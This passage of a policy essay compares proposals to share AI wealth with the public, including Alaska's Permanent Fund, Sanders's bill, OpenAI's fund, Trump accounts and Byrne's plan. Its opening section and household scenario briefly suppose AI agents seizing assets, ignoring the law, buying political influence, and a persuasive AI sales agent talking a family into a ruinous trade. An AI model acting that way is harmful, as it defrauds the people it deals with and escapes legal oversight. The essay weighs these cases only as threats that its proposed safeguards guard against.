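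A shutdown device gives owners a power that allottees lacked, because land cannot be switched off. Assadi similarly suggests that weaker AI agents might deter a seizure by threatening to destroy the data center they run on. But an owner who destroys a machine also loses the income from it, so a temporary shutdown is a more believable threat. One owner's shutdown would achieve little unless many others joined in.

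The risk of a needless shutdown depends on how many people it takes to trigger one. Suppose 1,000 people share a power plant, any one of them can turn it off, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of doing so through anger, error or a stolen password. The plant then has a 63 percent chance of at least one needless shutdown each year. Requiring 100 owners to act together would almost eliminate this risk if their mistakes were unrelated, but it would not stop a hacker who broke into the whole system or an AI that persuaded many owners at once. The requirement would also have to cover new equipment, because chips lose value so quickly that devices on today's chips would control little within a decade.

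| Safeguard | Main threat it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same shares as powerful owners | A law that targets endowments | Lawmakers abolish the accounts |
| Constitutional clause | A hostile majority | The government ignores the courts |
| Elections for people only | AI agents that want to change the law | Agents buy political influence |
| Shareholder veto | Harmful company decisions | The business moves to a new company |
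| Holdings in several countries | One hostile government | Governments target foreign owners |
| Shutdown devices | Powerful agents that ignore the law | Error, hacking or new equipment without them |

The first two safeguards are relatively cheap and don't create new dangers, so an endowment should have them from the beginning. Foreign holdings are also worth having, because a fund that invests worldwide needs them anyway. Shutdown devices would be hard to justify on power plants or hospitals, but a country could try them on equipment that people can safely do without for a few days.

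### Support for people who do not work

People may not need such strong defenses. According to Trammell and Ho, rich countries support people who do not work partly because taxpayers enforce each other's contributions. Anyone who evades tax faces a legal system that everyone else pays for, and the others keep paying because they would face it too if they stopped. In principle, this arrangement could continue after most work has lost its value.

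But Trammell and Ho also describe a less reassuring arrangement of the same type, in which robot owners all make yearly gifts to everyone else because each expects the others to insist on it. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the gifts. Existing welfare states are more secure because their recipients vote, but voters may have less power if AI agents do the work and own most of the wealth.

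Tribes on the Great Plains obtained large reservations by treaty while they were still strong enough to make war expensive, and the treaty promises lost much of their force once the balance of power changed. Workers today have bargaining power because they can strike, vote, and pay taxes that governments need. People who want constitutional protection, a shareholder veto or control over equipment should try to get it while they have this power, and should prefer safeguards that will still work after they have lost it.

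## Testing current AI wealth proposals

In 2026 politicians and companies proposed several plans to give the public a share of AI wealth. By December only Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for American children, were operating. The rest were a bill, a policy paper, some negotiations and two essays by a British member of parliament. A much older program, Alaska's Permanent Fund, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and Alaskans have argued for most of the past decade about how large the dividend should be.

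### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska's voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into it, and the state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. The legislature added a dividend by ordinary law, and the constitution does not mention it. The first version paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. Since then, every eligible resident, including children, has received the same amount in a given year.

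The dividend has varied greatly from year to year. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. Even without the one-time energy payment of $662 included in the 2022 figure, the dividend fell by half the next year.

Politics explains more of this than investment returns do. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so when oil revenue falls, the fund is the obvious source of money for schools and roads. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed spending its earnings on state government. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker nevertheless vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, which cut it to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature did not have to fund the dividend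 set by the formula in state law, and that the governor could veto money approved for it. In 2018 the legislature capped total yearly withdrawals at about 5 percent of the fund's average value, but it never settled how much of that should go to residents.

Alaska's Permanent Fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or roughly $120,000 for each of the state's approximately 740,000 residents. A 5 percent payout would be about $6,000 a person, six times the 2025 dividend. The rest of the money pays for public services, which benefit residents but don't give them cash for rent. Alaska has protected the fund's principal well but has barely protected the dividend, much as Congress protected the Osage minerals better than the income from them.

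### Sanders's bill for half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from powerful AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would give the Treasury enough new shares, for free, to own half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. If it later gave 10 new shares to its employees, it would have to issue 10 more for the fund. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

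As an asset, this stake would keep pace with an AI boom better than an index fund would, because it would include private companies and add new ones as they grew. It would also include hardware companies, which matters because economists disagree about whether software or chips will earn the profits. The fund would receive every class of shares, including any founders' shares with extra votes, in the same proportion as existing owners hold them. That would make it hard for managers to favor other shareholders over the fund. The main omission is foreign companies, so Americans would miss out on those companies' gains.

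A trust fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, and seven commissioners would manage it. The president would nominate them from lists provided by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or work for them within five years of leaving, and the commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter. These rules are stricter than any that Oklahoma's guardians faced. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, though the Trump administration has argued in court that such limits are unconstitutional.

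The commission's duties are less reassuring, because they do not include raising citizens' payments. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Citizens would not elect any of the commissioners.

The payments would depend on Congress. In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office promises that the bill would "guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives. Under the U.S. Senate text, Congress could withdraw 5 percent of the fund's value each year, minus costs, but would have to vote for the money every time. It could spend this on health care, education, housing or the environment as well as on direct payments. A very similar arrangement let Alaska's politicians cut the dividend. The bill describes AI as the product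 of "humanity's collective intelligence", yet it offers nothing to people in other countries.

Sanders had no official cosponsors when he introduced the bill, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### OpenAI's fund and the White House's ideas

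OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Nathan Gardels quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including companies that merely use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fund it. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

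Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested raising money through a tax paid in shares. As Gardels describes it, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. If they issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22 percent of each company after 10 years and half after 28. Altman's tax would therefore eventually match Sanders's, but investors would have decades to adjust, and citizens would wait as long for the full benefit.

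OpenAI's later offer was much smaller. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, with every other leading American AI developer contributing the same share to a fund modeled on Alaska's. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, from Tom's Hardware, values OpenAI's part at $42.6 billion. That is about $125 for each American, or $5 a year at a 4 percent payout. Sanders's figures imply that all the companies he would tax are worth $14 trillion. Even 5 percent of that would pay each American only about $82 a year at the same rate. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), by the blogger Cameron, cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the plan.

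President Trump has praised the general idea, telling reporters in June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His administration already holds stakes in as many as 30 companies, including 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. But the income from these holdings goes back to the government and is not set aside for any specific purpose (Fortune, 2026). If the government bought AI shares on the same terms, nobody would automatically receive a dividend.

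Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, supports a sovereign wealth fund, through which the government would own shares in AI companies. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would instead put the shares into Trump accounts, where they would belong to individual children, who could sell them as adults. Trump said "I might" when asked in October about taking a national stake in AI companies.

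### Trump accounts and Gerstner's gifts

Congress created Trump accounts in 2025, and they opened on July 4, 2026. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts* reports that the Treasury contributes $1,000 once for each baby born between 2025 and 2028. Families, employers and charities can add more, and older children can have accounts without the federal grant. The money belongs to the child, but nobody can normally withdraw it before the year the child turns 18.

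After that, the account follows most of the rules for an individual retirement account, an American savings account with tax advantages. Owners pay income tax on the gains when they withdraw them. Withdrawing them before age 59½ usually adds a 10 percent penalty, which discourages hasty sales but doesn't prevent them. Withdrawals for college costs and part of the price of a first home are exempt from the penalty. An owner who pledges the account as collateral for a loan owes tax as if they had withdrawn the money.

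The lock therefore ends on a date that any buyer can work out from a birth certificate. Millie Naharkey's abductors likewise timed their crime for shortly before she came of age. Most accounts are still too small to attract such attention. At 10 percent annual growth, $1,000 becomes about $5,600 after 18 years. At 25 percent, it becomes about $55,500, which would be worth stealing but would yield only $2,200 a year at 4 percent. The first account holders will turn 18 in 2027, so regulators could soon check whether anyone is offering them cash for their accounts.

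Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who helped bring about Trump Accounts, wants companies and rich people to fill them voluntarily. Michael and Susan Dell have given $6.25 billion. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, plans to give one SpaceX share, worth $165 at the time, to each of more than two million children, according to *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026). Gerstner predicted over $100 billion in further commitments within a year, according to Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B*. That would be about $1,370 for each of the country's roughly 73 million children.

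Gifts have an advantage over a public fund because they need no new law and the child owns the property at once. A later government that wanted it back would have to take it from millions of named people. But the donors choose who benefits. Shotwell's gift favors lower-income families in Texas, and Mirror Indy reports that Gerstner has pledged $250 for every child under five in Indiana who has an account. A share in one company is also riskier than the index funds Congress intended for these accounts, unless someone sells it and buys an index fund. The largest gap is that adults, who would lose their wages, get nothing.

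### Byrne's dividend fund for Britain

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in August 2026. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), he described it as a permanent public fund that would receive part of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help create private wealth. Two weeks later, in *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026), he argued that the state should get a share of the wealth as well as the taxes, because it will supply AI companies with scarce grid connections, planning permission, research funding and large contracts. He also cited a poll in which only 7 percent of the British public expected the benefits of AI to be fairly shared.

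Exchanging something a company needs for a stake in it is a better way to build an endowment than relying on charity. A government can require the stake in return for a grid connection, before the company has built anything and while it still needs the government's help. But this limits the fund to companies that want something from Britain. A foreign company that sells access to its AI model to British customers over the internet may need neither land nor electricity there.

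Byrne would build on the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which the government launched with £500 million in April 2026, according to 150sec. That is about £7 for each person in Britain. More than a third of the companies it has backed are American-owned, according to *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026). Foreign ownership need not hurt the public if the fund holds shares, because a dividend from an American-owned company is worth as much as one from a British company. Foreign ownership matters more when companies receive free computing time as public support and give no shares in return.

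### Terms of the plans

"Unsaid" in the table marks a question that the plan's published terms leave open.

| Plan | Who holds title | Can recipients sell or borrow? | Who manages it | Tax | Who can change the rules | People born later or living abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | The state | No shares to sell; creditors can seize most of a dividend | A state corporation | Federal income tax on dividends | Voters for the principal; legislature and governor for dividends | Newborns qualify; people who leave for good do not |
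| Sanders's bill | A trust fund in the US Treasury | No shares to sell; borrowing against payments unsaid | Seven commissioners | Tax on payments unsaid | Congress | Children included; Americans abroad unsaid |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | "Every citizen"; details unsaid |
| Trump administration's AI stakes | The government, or children under Bessent's version | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
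| Trump accounts, including Gerstner's gifts | The child | Locked until the year the child turns 18; a pledge then counts as a withdrawal | Private firms under federal rules | Deferred until withdrawal | Congress | Federal grant only for citizens born 2025–2028; gifts depend on donors |
| Byrne's dividend fund | A public fund | Recipients would not own the fund's shares | An expanded UK Sovereign AI Fund | Depends on the form of payment | Parliament | Later generations could share in a permanent fund |

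Trump accounts rank above the public funds on Trammell and Ho's scale of control. They are also the only plan in the table that lets an owner lose everything in a bad sale. A public fund removes that risk, but people's income from it depends on an annual vote unless its founders write the payment itself into the constitution.

Sanders's bill also has no clause protecting payments from creditors or from companies that offer cash for them in advance. A clause like Social Security's would be easy to add. Its absence suggests that the drafters thought much more about taking the shares than about what would happen to the money once people received it.

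### How large a fund would have to be

At Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion, the fund would hold about $20,600 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The bill's 5 percent payout would come to about $1,030 per person a year before costs. A 4 percent payout would come to about $820 and leave more in the fund to grow.

The US government's poverty guideline for a person living alone was $15,650 in 2025. To pay that much each year at 4 percent, the fund would need $391,000 per person, 19 times its starting value. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026) reports that Norway's fund is already worth more than $390,000 per citizen. But Norway has fewer than six million people and spent three decades saving its oil revenue. An American fund worth as much per person would hold $133 trillion.

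The next table shows how long the fund would take to get there if the population stays constant, and how long before it could pay the $40,000 a year used in earlier examples. The growth rates are after inflation and payouts, so a fund that pays out 4 percent needs a return of about 14 percent above inflation to grow at 10 percent.

| Growth per year | Years until it pays $15,650 | Years until it pays $40,000 |
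|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 80 |
| 10% | 31 | 41 |
| 20% | 16 | 21 |
| 30% | 11 | 15 |

Families would reach the federal poverty guideline sooner because they share a home. The 2025 guideline for four people was $32,150, about ten times what four payments would provide at first. If the fund grew 10 percent a year, four payments would reach that amount after 24 years.

Growth of 20 or 30 percent a year is possible only if AI transforms the economy, and that transformation could also push wages down and land prices up. A worker who loses a job in the second year cannot wait until the sixteenth, so ordinary taxes would have to supplement the fund in its early years even if the most optimistic forecasts are right. The fund's starting value is also uncertain, because investors would pay less for companies that had to issue half their shares to a government. If the fund were worth a third less, the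 first payment at 4 percent would be about $550.

### Objections to public ownership

Cameron's more immediate objection is that technology companies reinvest most of their profits and typically pay dividends of about 0.5 percent of their share value, a tenth of the 5 percent payout. At that rate, the $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make up the difference. The commission could press companies to pay larger dividends, but private shareholders would receive as much as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund the $350 billion it needs.

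The commission could also sell shares. Selling 4.5 percent of its holding each year would halve its stake and its votes in 15 years. Cameron concludes that a government cannot sustainably use the same shares both to regulate companies and to pay citizens. That is too strong, since companies that stop growing often pay large dividends, but it fairly describes the fund's first decade. The simplest remedy is to fund the payment from the cash the companies distribute and cover the rest with taxes.

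A fund that holds only AI companies would also make people's income depend on one industry. Futurism criticizes even OpenAI's diversified proposal for tying the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses. That is true for the Treasury, which would pay nothing for the shares, but a family that relied on the payments would still lose income. The drop would be sudden because the bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value in that year alone. If the fund lost half its value at the start of a year and did not recover, that year's payment would halve. With a five-year average, like Alaska's, that payment would fall by only a tenth.

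Swapping some of the shares for a worldwide index fund would reduce the risk further, but it would leave shareholders with fewer votes in AI companies. Some risk would remain because seven large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022.

Other critics worry that the government would profit from companies it regulates. When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Axios observed that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision, and Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want a public fund to protect themselves from regulation. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that voters would also have a reason to want AI companies to profit, whatever harm those companies caused.

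The government already has such an interest, however, because its 21 percent tax gives it $21 of every $100 in taxable profit. OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake would add 5 percent of the remaining $79, for a total of about $25. Under Sanders's bill, the total would be $60.50. The bill would therefore change the government's incentives a great deal, while OpenAI's offer would change them only slightly, though a direct relationship with one company could still give that company influence in other ways. To limit the damage, Sanders's bill would give the shares to a separate commission and ban using the fund to rescue failing AI companies. But the commission's payments to voters would rise with AI profits, so it would still feel pressure to be lenient with the companies.

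The American Action Forum, a think tank that favors free markets, also expects the opposite problem, that rival companies might start to act alike because federal representatives with the same five goals would sit on their boards. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same instructions. Nonvoting shares would solve this problem and part of the regulatory one. Sanders would probably reject them because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

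Some policy analysts quoted by The Center Square think the tax would handicap American companies and drive them abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home abroad would in most cases still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a substantial part of its business stayed in the United States. This would keep companies from avoiding the tax by moving only on paper, but a founder could still start the next company in another country.

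### One household under three designs

The main designs protect people from different dangers. Suppose a family of four has a stake worth $82,400, based on Sanders's estimate of $20,600 per person, that pays 4 percent, or $3,296 a year. In one design, the family owns fund units in an account and can sell them at any time. In another, it owns the same units, but the law bars anyone from selling, pledging or seizing them. In the third, a public fund owns all the assets and Congress votes on the dividend every year.

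First, suppose the family gets a $10,000 medical bill. With the freely saleable account, it can pay by selling units at the market price, but its yearly income falls permanently to $2,896. With either of the other designs, it has to borrow. At 18 percent interest, the rate Kiowa owners paid on overdue taxes, it would repay about $15,800, and the account's whole yearly payment would go to the lender for almost five years. The freely saleable account is clearly better in this case. A locked account is nearly as good if the fund lends the family the money at 5 percent, because the family would then repay about $11,100 in under four years.

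Next, a persuasive AI sales agent offers to exchange the family's stake for shares in a private company that are worth only a fifth as much. If the family holds the freely saleable account and accepts, its income falls to about $659 a year. The locked account's registry blocks the exchange. Under the public fund, the family has no units to trade, but the agent can offer cash for the next five dividends. At 40 percent interest, which is within the range federal investigators found in pension advances, the family would get about $6,700 for payments totaling almost $16,500. The family would receive the full dividend again in the sixth year.

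Finally, a new majority in Congress decides to keep half of the payouts for the general budget. With the public fund, it can simply leave the money out of a spending bill, and after the Alaska ruling a family that sued would have little chance of winning. To take the same amount from locked accounts, Congress would have to pass a special tax on them. The family would lose $1,648 a year but still own its units. It might argue that the accounts' tax exemption was its property. Choctaw and Chickasaw owners won with that argument in 1912, but the family's case would be weaker because it gave up nothing for its units. The freely saleable account is the hardest to single out for such a tax if it holds ordinary shares.

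| Shock | Freely saleable account | Locked account | Public fund dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 debt | $2,896 a year for good | Almost five years of payments lost, then $3,296 | Almost five years of payments lost, then $3,296 |
| Bad offer | $659 a year for good | $3,296 a year | Five years of payments sold cheaply, then $3,296 |
| Congress keeps half the payout | $3,296, unless Congress taxes all shareholders | $1,648, and the family keeps its units | $1,648, and the family has no units |

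Congress could also unlock the account, just as it lifted restrictions on selling 8 million acres of allotted land in Oklahoma in 1908. The family would then have no protection from the sales agent, though some owners would welcome the change.

If the family has another child, a public fund that pays everyone can include the baby at once. An account scheme needs a new grant, and under current law the Treasury's $1,000 goes only to children born through 2028. The rule suggested earlier, an equal share for every newborn, could fix this. If the family moves to Canada, it keeps its accounts but would lose a dividend like Alaska's. A public fund could fix that by paying citizens wherever they live, though voters at home might resent sending money to people who pay few of the country's taxes.
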